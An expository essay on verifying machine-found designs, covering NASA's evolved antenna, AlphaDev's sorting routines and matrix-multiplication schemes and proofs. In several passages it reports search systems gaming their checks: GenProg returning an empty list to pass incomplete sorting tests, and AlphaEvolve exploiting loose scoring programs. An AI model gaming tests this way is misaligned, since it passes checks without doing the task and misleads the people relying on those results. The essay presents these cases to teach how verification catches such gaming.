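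The program then multiplied each penalty by a weight that reflected how much the direction mattered. In the higher of the two frequency bands, the weight was 4.0 at 70 degrees from the axis and 0.4 within 35 degrees of it. A gain of −1.0 therefore led to a weighted penalty of 20 at 70 degrees and 2 within 35 degrees.

Near the axis, this score was stricter than the mission's requirements. A gain of −1.0 there was penalized even though it easily met the requirement of −5. Elsewhere the score could be too lenient. Because it summed penalties over hundreds of directions, an antenna that was excellent nearly everywhere but fell short in one narrow direction could still have scored well. Comparing the antenna's measured gain with the requirements direction by direction would reveal the shortfall.

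The new search produced ST5-33-142-7, which looks like a bent paper clip. NASA's summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, says that the group designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes, all within a month of the change. Tests in the Goddard chamber confirmed that ST5-33-142-7 met the revised requirements, and NASA approved it for flight.

### The comparison with the conventional antenna

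The contractor's antenna was a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound into a spiral. Because each satellite needed two antennas and its body would affect both, the Ames group measured them in pairs on a mock-up of the satellite. Linden and colleagues report an efficiency of 38% for two conventional antennas, 80% for one conventional and one evolved antenna, and 93% for two evolved ones.

They do not define efficiency, but in antenna engineering it normally means the share of the supplied power that leaves as radio waves. By that definition, the evolved pair radiated about 2.4 times as much power as the conventional pair from the same supply, a difference of 3.9 decibels. Efficiency does not measure where the power goes. An antenna could be 93% efficient and send nearly all its radio waves away from the Earth, which is why the requirements concern gain in particular directions.

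The efficiency figures also describe pairs of antennas rather than individual ones. If each antenna kept its own efficiency and received half the power, a mixed pair would be 65.5% efficient, the average of 38% and 93%. The mixed pair reached 80%, so either the power did not divide equally or the antennas and the satellite's body affected one another. Testing each antenna alone would not have revealed this.

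The comparison is a little unfair to the contractor. Besides the strict requirements, NASA had issued a "desired" pattern in which the gain rose from 0 dBic at 40 degrees to 4 dBic at 90 degrees. The contractor aimed for this pattern, and the mission's managers accepted the result. When Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered their antenna for an award in 2004, they wrote that it had met the mission requirements and the contractor's had not, which is true of the strict requirements. The 2008 paper calls the first two evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's antenna, whereas *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) says that both outperformed it.

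The evolved design had practical advantages regardless of how one reads the gain curves. It needed no phasing circuit, and the first version took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix.

### What the flight added

The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 and worked until NASA shut them down on 30 June. Carlisle and Webb, in *Space Technology 5*, explain that each carried one evolved antenna, facing north, and one helix, facing south. The satellites therefore flew with the mixed pair, not the 93% arrangement. The north-facing position mattered more for McMurdo in Antarctica, one of the main ground stations, because a north-facing antenna on a satellite above Antarctica points down at the Earth.

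Carlisle and Webb write that the evolved antennas were used extensively and "performed very well". NASA says on its *Enabling Technologies* page that the antenna "operated well within specification". Neither source gives a gain, signal strength or efficiency measured in orbit, and no such figures appear to be public. Carlisle and Webb give more detail about other parts, reporting, for example, that an experimental chip encoded about 330 million frames of data without a single bit error. Their paper draws on a longer validation report, which is export-controlled and open only to US persons who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

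The lack of numbers is less serious than it sounds, because the goal was a working link rather than a particular gain. For three months, ground stations sent commands to the satellites and received scientific data from them. But every satellite also had a conventional antenna, so the mission's success doesn't by itself show how much the evolved one contributed.

Kuroda, Allard and colleagues (2014) report in *Comm for Small Sats* that all three antennas on NASA's LADEE spacecraft, which orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014, came from a later version of the same evolutionary process. LADEE had no conventional antenna, so controllers could not have operated it by radio if all three had failed. It completed 100 days of science and a mission extension. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2015), who designed the antennas, report in *Automated Synthesis of a Lunar Satellite Antenna System* that the antennas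 performed above expectations and gave 65% more downlink coverage than the conventional ones NASA had considered.

### Designs that worked only in the model

Two anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected show what a search can return when nobody has to build the result. In one, Christian Gagné and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design a system of lenses. The resulting design beat two families of designs that an earlier article had identified as probably optimal by a factor of two, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick.

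In the other case, William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the football-shaped buckyball molecule. The fitness function used their well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which gave a very low energy but is physically impossible. The physicists corrected the model and tried again. The new results also had very low energies but violated a different physical law. The physicists then gave up on the collaboration.

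The lens problem came from the specification, which set no limit on thickness because nobody designing a camera would think of needing one. A lens 20 metres thick is physically possible, and the calculation of how light would pass through it may have been correct. The antenna's specification did limit size, with its 15.24 cm cylinder. The carbon problem was a fault in the model itself. The physicists had tested it on arrangements that carbon atoms might plausibly adopt, which don't include all the atoms sitting at one point.

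A search is good at finding such faults even when they are rare. Suppose a simulator gives design $x$ a quality of

$$\hat{q}(x) = q(x) + e(x),$$

where $q(x)$ is its real quality and $e(x)$ the simulator's error. Choosing the design with the highest $\hat{q}$ favours high quality and also favours errors that flatter the design. Imagine 1,000 antennas that are equally good, and a simulator whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 decibels. The antenna that looks best will on average look about 1.6 decibels better than it is. (Errors in a real simulator are not so tidy, and similar designs tend to share them.) With more candidates, the exaggeration grows.

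A safety margin in the score is useful but not enough, because the search can select for the simulator's errors. A measurement made after the search is valuable because the chamber's errors are unrelated to the simulator's, and the search could not have selected for them. A second simulator can provide part of the same protection at lower cost. For a later antenna, intended for a NASA communications satellite, Linden and colleagues took the one design that exceeded the specifications, then analysed and adjusted it with more accurate software before building it. The measurements largely agreed with the simulation.

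People could reject the thick lens and the superposed atoms on sight, without a chamber. Looking is much less reliable for accepting a design, or for rejecting one that is merely strange. Lohn and colleagues thought that expert designers would probably never have produced anything like ST5-3-10, and an expert judging the antennas by eye might well have rejected them too.

### Radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors

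Engineers now use similar methods to design radio chips. At very high frequencies, a chip needs small metal structures to guide and combine signals, and designers have traditionally chosen these from a stock of familiar shapes. In inverse design, the designer specifies the electrical behaviour and a program searches for a shape that produces it. One approach divides a layer of metal into pixels and decides for each whether to keep the metal. Even a grid of 16 by 16 pixels allows $2^{256}$ patterns, or about $10^{77}$. To speed up the search, designers often train a neural network to imitate an electromagnetic simulator. Each design's score is then the network's prediction of the simulator's output, so the search can exploit errors in both the network and the simulator.

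Here the designers have built the chips. In an early example, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Karahan, Liu and colleagues used deep learning to design both the metal structures and complete circuits, and measured amplifiers made this way. Later work such as *TACS-RF* (2026) cites this paper. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites two more from the same research group, led by Kaushik Sengupta. One, from 2025, demonstrates power amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz. The other, from 2026, lets the designer choose a style for the circuit "from classical to non-intuitive", so a strange appearance is now partly the designer's choice.

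Engineers usually test a microwave filter by comparing the signals that go in with those that come out. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) also measures the electric field, which can help show whether a filter works the way the simulation predicts, not just whether it gives the right output. Any such measurement applies first of all to the object tested, and some evolved circuits have worked only on the chip they evolved on.

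AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors have not been physically tested. Existing detectors send laser light along two arms, each several kilometres long, to measure tiny changes in the arms' lengths as a gravitational wave passes. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used AI to search for new arrangements of the optical parts. They found more than 50 that, in simulation, outperform the current plans for the next generation of detectors, and put them in a public collection called the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo.

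There are good reasons to take these designs more seriously than the carbon atoms. The search had to respect realistic experimental constraints, and Krenn and colleagues report that they came to understand designs that had first looked unorthodox. If physicists can explain why an arrangement should be more sensitive, it has support from theory as well as from its score. But the physicists who worked with Punch also had a well-tested model, and it failed on arrangements nobody had thought to test. An unfamiliar detector is by definition unlike the instruments physicists have used to check their simulations.

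Building a full-sized gravitational wave detector just to test a design would be extremely expensive, so most of the checking will have to rely on smaller experiments and better models. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to choose the length and orientation of fictional detectors at two sample sites, and a second method to tune the optics inside. They think such methods could help with real projects such as the Einstein Telescope, provided the data are precise and the simulations are detailed and realistic.

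## Discovered sorting routines and checking every input

A routine that sorts three numbers takes almost no effort to test, unlike a gravitational-wave detector. Sorting also has an exact definition, but people who write tests for sorting programs don't always use all of it.

### An empty list is always in order

GenProg is an evolutionary system for repairing software. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, and each modified program's fitness is the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order.

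The full definition has two parts. Suppose the numbers $r_1, \dots, r_n$ go in and $o_1, \dots, o_n$ come out. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, require that

$$o_i \le o_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i < n$$

and that, for every value $x$,

$$|\{i : o_i = x\}| = |\{i : r_i = x\}| .$$

A sorting routine is correct if its output never decreases and contains each value as often as the input does. Lincoln Laboratory's tests checked the first condition but left out the second. An empty list meets the first but not the second, because if the input is 3, 1, 2, the output should contain one 1, one 2 and one 3.

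Either condition is easy to meet alone. A program can always produce numbers in order by ignoring its input and writing 7, 7, 7, and it can always preserve the numbers it was given by doing nothing. Sorting is only difficult when both conditions apply. The empty list is therefore clearly an exploit under the divergence test, and the remedy was also obvious. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg produced properly repaired programs once the researchers had closed loopholes of this kind.

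### Building a program one instruction at a time

DeepMind's AlphaDev also searched for sorting programs, but its score covered the whole definition of sorting. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) focuses mainly on routines for three, four or five items. These matter because a program that sorts a long list usually splits it into short pieces and calls such a routine repeatedly.

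AlphaDev worked with a processor's basic instructions. A processor keeps the values it is working on in a few storage locations called registers. One instruction copies a value from one location to another, and a second compares two values. A third, the conditional move, copies a value only if the latest comparison had a particular result.

Mankowitz and colleagues turned writing such a program into a single-player game. AlphaDev starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per turn. It chooses each instruction much as AlphaGo chose its moves, using a neural network to guide a search. One wrong instruction can ruin the whole program.

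After each turn, the system runs the program on test inputs and compares every output with the correctly sorted list. Part of the reward depends on how well they match. This comparison covers both conditions, because only the correct list is in order and has the same numbers as the input. An empty list would have matched none of the answers. The rest of the reward is for speed, which the team judged by either the program's length or its running time.

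The best human-designed routines use a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each put two items in the right order. Sorting three items takes three steps. Each step takes four instructions (a copy, a comparison, and two conditional moves), which makes 12. Six more instructions load the numbers from memory and store them again, for a total of 18. AlphaDev found a routine with 17. Its routine for five items has 42 instructions, compared with 46 for the best human-designed one, and its routine for four items matches the human total of 28.

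### The swap move by hand

AlphaDev saved the instruction with what Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. Let the three numbers be $A$, $B$ and $C$. The network first orders the last two so that $B \le C$, and its remaining steps turn the three values into the output.

| Position in the output | Sorting network | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
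| Third | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

Only the first line differs. Since $C$ is never smaller than $B$, leaving it out cannot change which value is smallest.

For the input 2, 3, 1, the first step swaps the last two numbers, which gives $A = 2$, $B = 1$ and $C = 3$. The first output is min(2, 1) = 1. The second is max(min(2, 3), 1) = max(2, 1) = 2, and the third is max(2, 3) = 3.

The shortcut depends on that first step. If we apply AlphaDev's formulas directly to 3, 2, 1, we get min(3, 2) = 2, then max(min(3, 1), 2) = 2, then max(3, 1) = 3. The result, 2, 2, 3, is in order but has lost the 1, and it would have passed Lincoln Laboratory's tests.

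Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, identifies the instruction that AlphaDev made unnecessary. Just before the last comparison, the old routine copied the smaller of $A$ and $C$ into the first output's register, which already contained $A$. This copy looked useful but had no effect on the result. If the smaller of $A$ and $C$ is less than $B$, it must be $A$, because $C$ is at least as large as $B$, so the register doesn't change. Otherwise, the routine overwrites the register with $B$.

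Justine also ran her own translation of the fragment DeepMind published, and it turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3. She concluded that the fragment was only a building block and needed the first step too. It does need that step, but the missing step cannot explain her result, because the last two numbers in 3, 1, 2 are already in order. Her translation works when the second number is larger than the third and fails when it is smaller, so she probably reversed the comparisons. The complete routine she gives afterwards does sort.

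DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* by Mankowitz and Michi (2023), compares the swap move to Move 37 and describes it as something that "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". Both moves look like mistakes, but anyone who accepts that $B \le C$ can prove the swap move correct in one line, whereas Go experts still had to argue about Move 37 after the game was over.

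### Why a handful of tests can be a proof

Testing normally shows only that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. Three 32-bit numbers can take $2^{96}$ combinations, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, and no computer could test them all.

A check doesn't have to try every possible input, because AlphaDev's routines for a fixed number of items only compare and copy. They contain no numbers of their own and do no arithmetic. For example, the input 40, 7, 900 has its smallest number in the middle and its largest at the end, as does 2, 1, 3. Every comparison therefore comes out the same way for both inputs, so every conditional move does the same thing and the numbers finish in the same places. If the routine sorts 2, 1, 3, it must also sort 40, 7, 900.

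One test for each possible ordering therefore covers every input of $n$ different numbers. There are $n!$ orderings, which is 6 for three items, 24 for four and 120 for five.

Ullrich and Hack use this argument to conclude that a routine that passes these tests is correct for all inputs. This conclusion can fail when some numbers are equal. For example, a routine for two numbers might copy the first into a spare register if it is smaller than the second, copy the second if it is smaller than the first, and then treat the register's contents as the minimum. It handles 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly, but given 5, 5 it copies nothing, so its "minimum" is whatever the register contained before.

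Testing orderings with ties as well, such as 1, 1, 2, closes this gap. Mankowitz and colleagues did so, which raised the number of tests to 13, 75 and 541. A computer can still run these easily, and the results establish that AlphaDev's routines sort correctly as securely as a mathematical proof would.

Leaving out some of the orderings would have been a serious mistake. Ullrich and Hack tried this with another search method, hoping to find a routine for four items more quickly. After 23 minutes, the method found a program that passed the reduced tests, but neither that program nor any other it found before time ran out sorted every input. Nothing in the search favored programs that also worked on the missing orderings.

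Not all of AlphaDev's other results had such strong support. Mankowitz and colleagues also used it to find a routine for decoding numbers in Protocol Buffers, a data format developed by Google. The new routine ran about three times as fast as the human-written one. They checked the candidates on 80 inputs that covered common uses. The argument about orderings doesn't apply here because the routine does arithmetic with fixed numbers, so the 80 tests are good evidence that it works but don't prove it.

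### A cheaper test that does not work here

By the zero-one principle, a sorting network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will correctly sort any numbers. Checking a network with $n$ inputs therefore takes only $2^n$ tests, which for large $n$ is far fewer than the $n!$ needed to test every ordering.

| Items | Sequences of 0s and 1s | Orderings without ties | Orderings with ties |
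|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 75 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 541 |
| 6 | 64 | 720 | 4,683 |
| 8 | 256 | 40,320 | 545,835 |

The principle requires each step to compare two values and put those same two in order. In AlphaDev's programs, comparing and moving are separate instructions, so a program can compare one pair and then, depending on the result, move a different value.

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that this matters with a 26-instruction program for sorting four items. It sorts all 16 sequences of 0s and 1s correctly, but when the input is 4, 3, 2, 1, it returns 2, 2, 3, 4, losing the 1 and duplicating the 2. Four items that are all 0s and 1s always include repeats, so a program can copy the wrong item without the error showing in the output.

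This program is also two instructions shorter than the best known routine for four items, so a search that rewarded short programs and used the zero-one test would have favored it.

Mankowitz and colleagues found a way to use the faster test safely. They proved that the test works if every conditional move involves only values within the range of the two values last compared, and they restricted AlphaDev to such programs when it searched for routines that sort six to eight items. The restriction might have ruled out some good programs, but AlphaDev still saved three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

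### Faster than what?

The title of the AlphaDev paper promises faster algorithms as well as correct ones. Speed is a second intended outcome, and it is harder to verify. A routine's running time depends on the processor, the compiler that translates the code, the data and the program around it, and no list of 13 cases covers all of those. (A program can also fake its timings, though nobody has suggested that AlphaDev's did.)

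For routines that sort a fixed number of items, AlphaDev's reward depended on the number of instructions, a proxy for speed. Mankowitz and colleagues checked this proxy by timing correct programs of different lengths. For three to seven items, the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98.

They also wanted routines that accept any number of items up to a maximum. These contain branches, points where the program jumps to one piece of code or another. The correlation between program length and running time was 0.65 for up to three items, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five. In the last case, longer programs tended to be faster, so rewarding short programs would have pushed the search toward slower ones.

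The team therefore timed these programs directly. Other work on a shared computer can slow a program down but hardly ever speeds it up, so they used the fifth percentile of many measurements instead of the average. They used 100 machines for the final comparison. AlphaDev's routines took 4% to 6% less time than the human benchmarks.

Instruction count doesn't fully determine a routine's speed, even when the routine has no branches. Ullrich and Hack found all 5,602 of the shortest possible routines for sorting three items, given a certain set of instructions, and timed them. In one test the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9, although both had the same number of instructions.

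The figures that attracted the most attention came from libc++, a widely used C++ library from the LLVM project. DeepMind translated AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five items into C++, and the project accepted them. Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for lists of five items and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000.

The first figure is sound, but it overstates the value of the new discovery. The new library routines avoid branches, which are slow when the processor wrongly predicts which way the program will go. Human programmers already knew how to do this. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gains to both the lack of branches and the swap move, but judging by their own measurements, most of the improvement must have come from removing the branches. The routine for four items, an ordinary sorting network without the swap move, cut the running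 time by 57% to 75%, depending on the processor and the type of number. The routine for three items, which uses the swap move, cut it by 49% to 67%.

The figure for long lists needs more qualification. Mankowitz and colleagues measured the change for 262,144 items on three processors.

| Type of number | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit whole numbers | 0.97% faster | 1.69% faster | No significant change |
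| 64-bit whole numbers | 1.27% faster | 0.48% faster | 2.78% faster |
| Numbers with a fractional part | 1.22% slower | 1.55% faster | 0.80% faster |

The new code is typically about 1% faster, and in one case it is slower. Even a 1% gain is useful in a routine that computers call trillions of times a day, but the headline figure is among the more favourable results.

These library measurements all compare AlphaDev's code with the code it replaced, and it does less well against other good code. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, wrote a straightforward C++ routine for sorting three items and timed it on inputs drawn at random from the 13 orderings. AlphaDev's routine took between 6% and 29% longer than Neri's, depending on the compiler and processor. Recent compilers turn Neri's code into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. He thinks somebody had very likely written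 the same routine before.

In Ullrich and Hack's timings, whether AlphaDev's or Neri's routines were faster depended on the test. On their own, AlphaDev's took 6.7 milliseconds and Neri's took 7.1. But larger sorting programs ran faster with Neri's, taking 776 milliseconds rather than 787 in one case and 1,220 rather than 1,297 in another. The fastest of Ullrich and Hack's own routines beat AlphaDev's in all three tests. But they chose it because it had the best time out of thousands, so part of its lead may be luck, as with an antenna that looks best out of 1,000 in a simulator.

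On Justine's computer, a program that used the special routines sorted 255 megabytes per second. When she removed them and let a simple general method sort the short pieces, the speed rose to 275. This was one program on one machine, but it shows that speeding up one part of a program doesn't always speed up the whole program.

AlphaDev's routines are clearly faster than the old library code on very short lists and usually a little faster on long ones. The evidence does not support the broader claim that they beat the best human-written routines.

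### Was 17 the minimum?

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items. They said they had proved this by going through about $10^{32}$ programs, which took more than three days even with shortcuts. This claim is much stronger than a claim that one program works, because it covers every possible shorter program.

Neri disproved it as stated with two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. It puts the first two numbers in order and compares the larger with the third. If the third is smaller, the program swaps the two and repeats the loop. A loop makes a program shorter but not necessarily faster. Here the processor carries out 10 or 20 instructions, depending on the input.

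The other program has 15 instructions and no branches. It combines the results of three comparisons into one number, then looks up that number in a table to find where each item should go.

This second program has a flaw that testing the orderings of 1, 2 and 3 would not reveal. Two of its instructions interpret the result of a comparison as if every number were non-negative, so −1 is treated as 4,294,967,295. Given −1, 1, 2, the program returns 1, 2, −1. It passes the tests because it compares small positive numbers correctly, but the argument from orderings assumes that it compares all numbers correctly. The program is still correct for data that are never negative. The 14-instruction program does not have this problem, so it remains a good counterexample.

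Mankowitz and colleagues presumably meant programs made only of copies, comparisons and conditional moves. Ullrich and Hack examined that narrower claim and found that it held. They did not count the six instructions that load the numbers into registers and store them afterwards. The minimum for three items was 11 instructions, or 17 with those six included.

They also settled the case of four items, which Mankowitz and colleagues had thought infeasible. A two-week search found no working program of 19 instructions, so the minimum is 20, which the ordinary sorting network already achieves. Eight more instructions for loading and storing bring the total to 28, which AlphaDev matched but could not have beaten. The problem with ties does not affect these results, since a program that cannot sort distinct numbers cannot sort every input.

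Ullrich and Hack did all this with a conventional search on a notebook computer. The search builds programs one instruction at a time, as AlphaDev does, but without a neural network. It runs each unfinished program on every ordering at once and treats two programs as the same if they leave the same values in the registers. It also discards any program that has permanently erased one of the numbers, which enforces the condition that Lincoln Laboratory's tests had left out.

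| Items | Ullrich and Hack's search | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.097 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | About 17.5 hours |

The fastest settings, which produced these times, also discard unpromising programs and may miss some of the shortest ones. Ullrich and Hack turned off this discarding for the proof about four items. They could not run AlphaDev themselves because DeepMind had not released all the code, so they used its reported times, which came from much more powerful hardware. The swap move is correct whichever method finds it, but the comparison suggests that finding it did not require reinforcement learning.

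The minimum number of instructions also depends on which ones the programmer may use. Processors have instructions that return the smaller or larger of two values. With these, Ullrich and Hack needed 8 instructions to sort three items instead of 11, and the routine took 4.57 milliseconds instead of 5.80. For long lists, handling many numbers with each instruction saves more time. A Google sorting program that does this reached 1,155 megabytes per second on Justine's computer, over four times the speed of her own program.

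AlphaDev's work is still in use. LLVM's source code, as indexed in August 2026, contains a routine for sorting five items that is built from the swap move. The library uses this routine for data suited to sorting without branches.

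## Machine-found mathematics and what a checked proof settles

Thirteen tests are enough to check a sorting routine for three numbers, but most mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases. A proof covers all of them at once and is usually much easier to check than to find. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, regardless of how the factors were found.

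The same is true when a machine does the searching. The check, which for matrix multiplication is school algebra, uses only what the search returned, so nobody has to trust or understand the search.

### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices $A$ and $B$ gives a third, $C$, whose top right entry is $c_{12} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. The other three entries follow the same pattern, so the usual method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven:

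$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})
\end{aligned}$$

The four entries of $C$ are then

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5\\
c_{21} &= m_2+m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6 .
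\end{aligned}$$

These formulas look arbitrary, but multiplying out the brackets shows that they work. For the top right entry,

$$m_3+m_5 = a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}.$$

The two middle terms cancel and leave the right answer, whatever the numbers are. Doing the same for the other three entries completes the proof.

Any scheme of this kind can be checked in the same way. Number the entries of each matrix. In product $r$, let $u_i^{(r)}$ be the coefficient of the entry $a_i$ and $v_j^{(r)}$ the coefficient of $b_j$, and let $w_k^{(r)}$ be the coefficient with which the product counts towards $c_k$. The scheme is correct if, for every $i$, $j$ and $k$,

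$$\sum_{r} u_i^{(r)} v_j^{(r)} w_k^{(r)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i b_j \text{ belongs in } c_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

There are 64 of these equations for 2-by-2 matrices and 4,096 for 4-by-4 matrices. A laptop can check all 4,096 in a moment, but finding coefficients that satisfy them is extremely hard.

Strassen's expansion never swaps the order of two factors, so it still works when the entries are themselves matrices, for which $AB$ and $BA$ usually differ. The method therefore extends to larger matrices. Two 4-by-4 matrices, for example, can each be divided into four 2-by-2 blocks. Applying the seven formulas to the blocks gives seven block products, and using the formulas again to compute each product brings the total to 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* gives the same reason for studying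 only schemes that respect the order of multiplication.

### 47, 48 or 49?

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications. AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaGo, treated the search for such schemes as a game. The 47-multiplication scheme works in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. A term that appears twice in the expansion disappears in this arithmetic but would leave an error with ordinary numbers. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 multiplications.

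In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications. *Strassen, minus one* describes AlphaEvolve as an agent that repeatedly changes and tests code. The language model Gemini suggests the changes, and an automated checker keeps only schemes that compute the right product. AlphaEvolve has exploited loosely written scoring programs on other problems, but anyone can check this scheme by expanding the algebra, without using AlphaEvolve's scorer.

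The expansion is too long to do comfortably by hand. In May 2025, a member of the Lean community, who write computer-checked proofs, reduced the task to showing that 16 huge polynomials simplify to zero (Lean community, 2025). One obstacle was that the software's algebra routine did not seem to apply the rule $i^2 = -1$.

The $i$ appeared because AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers. The scheme still gives the right answer for real matrices, but its multiplications may then involve complex numbers, and each complex multiplication normally takes three or four real ones. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed this drawback with a 48-multiplication scheme that works in any number system that allows halving, including the fractions and the real numbers.

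Oddly, 48 was already possible in 1968. Shmuel Winograd had noticed that

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2 .$$

Each of the last two products involves only one row of $A$ or only one column of $B$, so a program can calculate it once and reuse it. For 4-by-4 matrices this takes 32 multiplications for the mixed products, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns. But the identity assumes that $x_2y_2 = y_2x_2$, which fails when the entries are matrices, so the method does not work on blocks.

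| Method | Multiplications | Kind of numbers | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | Any | Yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Any for which $xy = yx$ | No |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | Any | Yes |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Modulo 2 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex | Yes |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025 | 48 | Any that can be halved | Yes |

Every scheme in the table is correct, but saying that one "beats" another means little without specifying the numbers and the use.

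### The exponent is 9/4

For large matrices, mathematicians care less about the exact count than about how fast it grows. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines the exponent $\omega$ as the greatest lower bound of all $\rho$ for which two $n$-by-$n$ matrices can be multiplied in at most a constant times $n^\rho$ operations. Applying Strassen's formulas repeatedly gives an exponent of $\log_2 7 \approx 2.807$. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method gives $\log_4 48 \approx 2.792$, but other methods had already lowered the bound to about 2.37.

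The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. OpenAI proved in early October 2026 that the exponent is at most 9/4, and on 24 November that it is exactly 9/4.

The October proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. Shpilka (2026) constructed one on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026) gave another three days later in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Doğan and colleagues simplified OpenAI's argument and extended it to every field (a number system with the usual four operations).

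Pass's construction starts with a cancellation much like Strassen's. Take a polynomial $A$ and several others, $P_1, P_2, P_3$ and so on. Then

$$A(P_1 - zP_2) + zA(P_2 - zP_3) = AP_1 - z^2AP_3 .$$

With $c$ such products instead of two, the result is $AP_1 - z^cAP_{c+1}$. If $c$ is large enough, the powers of $z$ in these two terms are far apart. The first can therefore be read off directly, and the other products follow one by one. Pass uses the gap between the two terms to fit in part of one more product. This yields $c+2$ results from $c$ multiplications, at the cost of slightly longer polynomials. After many repetitions, the method achieves any exponent above

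$$\frac{3}{2} \cdot \frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)} .$$

For $c = 10$ this is about 2.367, already below the record of 2.371177 that stood before OpenAI's results. As $c$ grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the whole expression approaches 9/4.

Expanding brackets can confirm that a fast scheme works, but not that no faster one exists, because that is a claim about every possible algorithm. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the November proof handles this by assuming that some algorithm beats 9/4 and using it to repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. This would eventually make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows.

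Neither half of the result makes computers faster. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because the constants hidden in the $O$ are enormous, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's original argument gives no matrix size at which it would be competitive. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, $n^3$ is a billion and $n^{9/4}$ is about 5.6 million, but a large enough constant cancels that difference. To get speed from AlphaTensor, DeepMind rewarded measured running time on particular chips.

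The result is also weak for small matrices. According to Maier, the November paper proves that $n$-by-$n$ matrices need at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, rounded up. For 4-by-4 matrices that minimum is 12, so the best possible scheme could still use far fewer than 47.

### What a proof checker establishes

The November manuscript is 111 pages long and depends on other new manuscripts, so few people could check it by reading. OpenAI therefore also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for precise definitions, statements and proofs (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics written in Lean.

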